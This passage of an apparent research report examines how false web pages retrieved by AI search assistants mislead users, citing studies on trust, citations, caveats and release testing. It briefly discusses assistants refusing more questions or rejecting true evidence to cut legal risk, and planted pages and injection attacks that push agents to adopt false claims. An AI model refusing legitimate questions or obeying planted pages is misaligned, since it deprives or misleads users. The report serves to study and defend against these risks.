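Even if false pages rarely decide an answer, they could still cause many wrong answers because people search so often. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) puts Google's traffic at 16 billion searches a day. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that about 18% of searches by a panel of US adults produced an AI Overview in March 2025. If that share applied worldwide, overviews would appear nearly 3 billion times a day. If false pages made one in every 100,000 of them wrong, Google would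 show about 29,000 wrong overviews a day.

Ordinary searches also turn up unreliable sources. Aral and colleagues took 12,000 queries from collections of real searches, including shopping searches and the most popular Google queries, and ran them in both 2024 and 2025 from locations around the world. AI results linked to significantly more low-credibility sites and fewer highly credible ones than traditional results did. But even a small difference can be statistically significant among 2.8 million results, and a site with a poor rating may still be right on a particular question.

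Each answer may also draw on many pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and the answers with citations had nine citations on average. If each page independently had a 0.5% chance of being wrong on the point in question, about 4.4% of answers drawing on nine pages would use at least one false page. But the other eight pages would often give the right answer, so the false page would seldom determine the answer, though none of these studies measures how often it does.

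False pages can also matter much more during short periods than a yearly average would show. Full Fact (2026) argues in its annual report on the UK that elections and crises increase the need for accurate information just when claims are harder to verify. Most questions about a new rumor may come within a few hours, before anyone has published a correction. The first premise is therefore much stronger for breaking news, obscure subjects and the targets of propaganda than for everyday questions.

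### What the model does not control

Search companies decide whether users see an AI answer. Aral and colleagues found that Google showed an AI Overview for 1% of searches about Covid in 2024 and 66% of the same searches in 2025. They link the increase to the new US administration's reversal of policy on Covid misinformation, although comparing two dates can't establish the cause. Google still showed no overviews in France or Turkey in 2025. Where overviews appeared, they displayed sources for only 50% of Covid searches, compared with 92% of other searches.

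Page design can also change an answer's influence. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. AI summaries shifted attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle. The difference was small, and position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

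In the BBC question test by Suzgun and colleagues, over 70% of errors began in the search step, and better judgment of false pages would not have prevented most of them. But when false pages reach a model, its judgment can matter a lot, since attack success rates in SearchGEO ranged from 0% to 31.4% depending on the model.

The evidence doesn't show that the model's judgment matters more than ranking or design, but better rejection would reduce misinformation even if it doesn't. Because the terms in the formula multiply, halving the share of questions that retrieve a false page would help as many people as halving the adoption rate. Doing both would reduce the number of misled users from 50,000 to 12,500. With better ranking, fewer false pages would reach the model, but better rejection would still help as long as some did.

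### Whether people open the sources

People rarely open the sources an AI answer cites. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

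The true rate of source checking may be slightly higher than 1%, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, after the panel had made its searches. The differences between pages with and without overviews remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the query and each user's habits, but the study was observational, so it can't show that the overviews caused people to click less.

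People may not open the sources even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, but students clicked only about 12% of the time. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the assistants above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, and some students may have relied on what they already knew.

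*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which found that people who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong answers. But checking a source works best when the assistant has misreported an accurate page. If the assistant has faithfully repeated a false page, a user who opens it will find the same false claim and may become more confident in it. The user would need to look for another source to discover the error.

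### Whether people believe the answers

People don't believe everything an AI tells them. In a March 2026 YouGov poll for Full Fact, only 20% of UK adults said they trusted AI tools to provide accurate and reliable information. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the US the same information, presented as either AI or traditional search results. People trusted it less when they thought AI had produced it.

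Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations don't support it. In Li and Aral's experiment, broken or invented links increased trust about as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) that even random citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, possibly because checking made them more skeptical or because skeptical people are more likely to check.

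A general rating of trust doesn't show whether someone will accept a particular claim. The experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because it measured attitudes after people had seen a summary. Summaries emphasizing benefits or harms moved readers towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who saw no summary. The summaries concerned debated issues, not claims known to be false, and the researchers don't report how long the effect lasted.

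AI answers can also correct false beliefs. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's accuracy in judging misinformation rose by an average of 21 percentage points when they could discuss it with an AI. Aral and colleagues describe two other experiments in which people using AI search were about as accurate as those using traditional search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. People therefore seem to follow AI answers whether they are right or wrong. This makes debunking a false claim more valuable than the formula suggests, because it may also correct a user who already believed the claim.

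The studies support the premise that users seldom check answers, but they don't show how many users believe a false one. The 40% in the example could be too high for a political claim that the user already rejects, and too low for an opening time or product specification that the user has no reason to doubt.

### Whether people notice a caveat

An assistant might repeat a false claim in its first sentence and add a warning several paragraphs later. The warning can protect the user only if they read and understand it.

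Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested the position of general disclaimers with 52 people. Each person rated about ten short texts on finance, health or AI, which had a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, a banner at the top, or no disclaimer. These are the average ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5:

| Disclaimer | Reported influence |
|---|---|
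| None | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Some participants took the warnings about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them more confident in the text. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated the influence of a disclaimer at 3.12, so the question was a poor measure of whether anyone had noticed a warning. The disclaimers were generic, and the texts contained ordinary guidance that people had little reason to reject. A specific statement that a source is false might work much better.

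A warning may be more effective if people see it first. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before a conversation helped people resist a model that tried to change their views. However, that warning was about the model, and a user misled by a false page needs to know which claim is wrong.

Warnings can also lower trust in correct information. Li and Aral colored parts of AI answers to show how confident the model was. This lowered people's trust in the answers, whether all the highlighted text was marked as low confidence or some was marked as high confidence. By contrast, Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence highlighting reduced reliance on wrong answers without slowing people down. They recommend adding badges to disputed claims. Such a badge is useful only if it lowers belief in false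 claims more than in true ones.

Limited evidence favors correcting a false claim at the start of the answer. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, summaries had more influence at the top of a page. Users who stop reading early will also miss a warning that comes later.

### Whether deceivers would adapt

People who plant false pages could respond to better models by making their pages more convincing. Bi and colleagues found that agents recommended invented products more often when the planted pages added apparent support. A test with last year's false pages could therefore overstate how well a model will do next year.

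The best reply is that many false pages don't come from deceivers. Nobody is likely to rewrite an outdated company profile or an April Fools' story because models get better at recognizing it. Suppose that accidental errors misled 30,000 of the 50,000 users in the example and deliberate deception misled the other 20,000. Halving the adoption rate for accidental errors alone would mean 15,000 fewer misled users, even if deceivers adapted and misled as many as before.

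Adapting may also take deceivers time and money. A model is easy to fool if it accepts any confidently worded page. If it instead checks whether its sources have separate origins, a deceiver has to build several that appear unrelated. This won't stop a well-funded campaign, and machine-written text makes the work cheaper, but the added expense and effort could still deter people who would profit only slightly from each false page.

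### Whether more trust would cancel the gain

If assistants made fewer mistakes, people might trust them more and be more likely to believe the mistakes that remained. The table shows how this could affect the example:

| Adoption rate | False answers | Share of users who believe them | Users misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125,000 | 40% | 50,000 |
| 12.5% | 62,500 | 40% | 25,000 |
| 12.5% | 62,500 | 60% | 37,500 |
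| 12.5% | 62,500 | 80% | 50,000 |

If belief rose from 40% to 60%, half the benefit would disappear, and if it doubled to 80%, all of it would. If the adoption rate fell below 10%, the number of misled users could not return to 50,000 even if belief reached 100%.

However, the table counts only errors caused by decisive false pages, and greater trust would also lead more people to believe other errors. Suppose that 1% of the other 99.5 million answers are wrong because the model misread a page or invented a fact. If belief in these wrong answers also rose from 40% to 60%, they would mislead another 199,000 people, far more than the 12,500 saved in the third row. The total number of people misled would increase if more than about 0.06% of the other answers were wrong.

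This would be a serious objection if better rejection could raise trust that much. But halving the adoption rate corrects only 62,500 of the 100 million answers, or about one in 1,600, and few users would notice. Things people can see, such as citations or advertising, are more likely to increase trust. More trust would also lead about 19.7 million more people in the example to believe a correct answer. Whether that outweighs 199,000 more false beliefs depends on what the answers are about, since believing a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than doubting a correct film date.

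People might also become less careful. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, participants judged new claims without help immediately after using the AI. By the fourth week, their accuracy on these claims had fallen by 15.3 percentage points, mainly because they had become worse at recognizing fake content. Their unaided accuracy before each AI session did not change significantly, so the fall may reflect temporary reliance or tiredness rather than a lasting loss of skill. Even a temporary effect would be a concern if people evaluate other claims soon after using an assistant.

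An error in a widely used assistant can also reach many people at once. Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in traditional search results. In *Synthetic Sources?*, the citations were concentrated on relatively few sites, with a Gini index of 0.68 (0 means every site is cited equally, and a value near 1 means almost all citations go to one site). If a million people ask the same question and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100,000 people will get a wrong answer. If every answer depends on the same page and the same model, there may instead be a 10% chance that all million are wrong. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but a million people getting a wrong answer at once could do much more damage during an election or a bank panic.

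Better rejection makes such a failure less likely, and a developer that discovers one can correct it for everyone. Traditional search has no single answer to correct. The developer may take longer to notice the error if few users open the sources.

### Who decides what is false

A model needs some standard for what is true to reject false claims, and a government or company that sets this standard could use it to suppress opinions or make the model reject accurate but inconvenient reports. For example, in NewsGuard's comparison of Chinese and Western chatbots, the Chinese ones refused to address several claims about Taiwan that the Western ones discussed.

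No institution is an obvious judge for everyone. In Full Fact's poll, more people distrusted than trusted each institution it asked about, except government department websites. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that no one person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its existing rules, and changed some rules where they disagreed. A survey can help settle how a model should discuss a disputed subject, but it can't establish whether a factual claim is true.

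The strongest reply is that many errors don't involve a real dispute. A model can check who runs a company or whether a treaty was signed without taking a political side. When the evidence is divided, the assistant can describe the disagreement instead. Some cases will remain difficult, particularly when people dispute whether the evidence is divided. Developers can make their decisions easier to challenge by having the assistant show what evidence it used and why it rejected a page.

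Search companies can't avoid making such choices either, because every ranking puts some pages above others. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked to fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones than traditional search did. This shows that changing how a system chooses sources can alter the political mix even without an explicit rule about false claims. It doesn't show that either selection was biased, since the most relevant sources need not be politically balanced.

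### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, says that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". This rule concerns prompt injection, and a model may still use the page as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the underlying chain of command as a way to decide which instructions apply.

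Other parts of the October 2025 version deal more directly with false claims. On factual questions, models should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a subject has several serious viewpoints, they should give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and evidence, and they should avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view. The rules on honesty also require models to express uncertainty and not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model would break the rule on withholding information if it recognized that a page central to its answer was fabricated but repeated the page's claim without a warning.

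OpenAI added to this guidance in August 2026, clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced unnecessary caveats, according to the same notes. These aims are compatible if the model can distinguish useful warnings from routine disclaimers, but training against caveats in general could also remove the useful ones.

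Documents like these, and Google's explainer on AI Mode, describe how a developer wants its models to behave, not how well they do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so only tests can show whether a particular model rejects false pages.

### What to test before release

A developer could test each new version in the finished product, with its normal search engine and instructions, and insert controlled pages into the search results. This would avoid publishing false claims on the web. The test should cover several situations:

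| What the model receives | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A false page and some true ones | Adoption rate and override rate |
| A false page with no true one | Adoption, abstention and warnings |
| A true page in place of the false one | False rejection rate |
| A true page that corrects the model's memory | How often the answer uses the new fact |
| Several copies of one report, or several independent reports | How much each set changes the answer |

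The questions should cover events after the training cutoff and subjects with few reliable pages, and they should be in different languages. Testers should keep some questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on the answers. They should also let someone who knows the model's defences try to get around them.

Rejection of true evidence needs as much attention as adoption of false evidence. In the running example, 99.5 million questions do not retrieve a decisive false page. If extra suspicion made the model lose the correct answer on 0.1% of these, 99,500 people would get a worse answer. That could outweigh the benefit of misleading 25,000 fewer people, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

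Detecting a small rise in false rejections also takes a much larger test than detecting a large fall in adoption. A developer needs about 150 cases for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adoption rate from 25% to 12.5%. For the same chance of detecting a rise in the false rejection rate from 2% to 3%, the developer needs about 3,800 cases for each version. Both figures assume separate questions for the two versions and a 5% significance level. A developer who tests only a few hundred true pages could therefore miss a change that would affect millions of answers.

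If a model adopts none of 300 false pages in a test, its true adoption rate could still be about 1%. Developers should report how many cases they tested and ask each question more than once, because the same model may answer it differently each time.

Finally, testers should show the answers to people and measure what they believe afterwards. This would show whether users notice corrections and whether corrections also make them doubt true claims. A developer could publish all these results in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. It should also decide before testing how much false rejection it will accept in return for a lower adoption rate. Otherwise, it could choose a standard that the model happens to meet.

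### Legal duties

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including harm to elections and public health. These duties apply to the service as a whole and do not make every false answer illegal. An AI summary inside a large search engine fits this framework fairly easily, but whether a stand-alone chatbot fits depends on whether the law treats it as a search engine.

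Full Fact argues that UK law has fallen behind and that responsibility is divided among too many bodies. It recommends similar duties for large platforms, search engines and AI systems in the UK. It also wants AI companies to have their systems clearly show sources, uncertainty and limitations, especially on health, politics and finance. Full Fact campaigns for these changes, so its report is a case for reform as well as an assessment of the law.

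Requiring assistants to show sources would not by itself stop them from repeating false claims from the pages they retrieve. It could even make people more likely to believe those claims, since people trust answers with citations more. A duty to assess risks could do more if it required companies to measure how often their assistants repeat false claims and to give outside researchers enough access to check.

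If companies faced penalties for false answers but none for withholding true ones, they could reduce their legal risk by making assistants refuse more questions. Requiring companies to report both how often their assistants adopt false evidence and how often they reject true evidence would make that tactic visible. OpenAI's Model Spec says that when a law requires an assistant to leave something out, the assistant should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.
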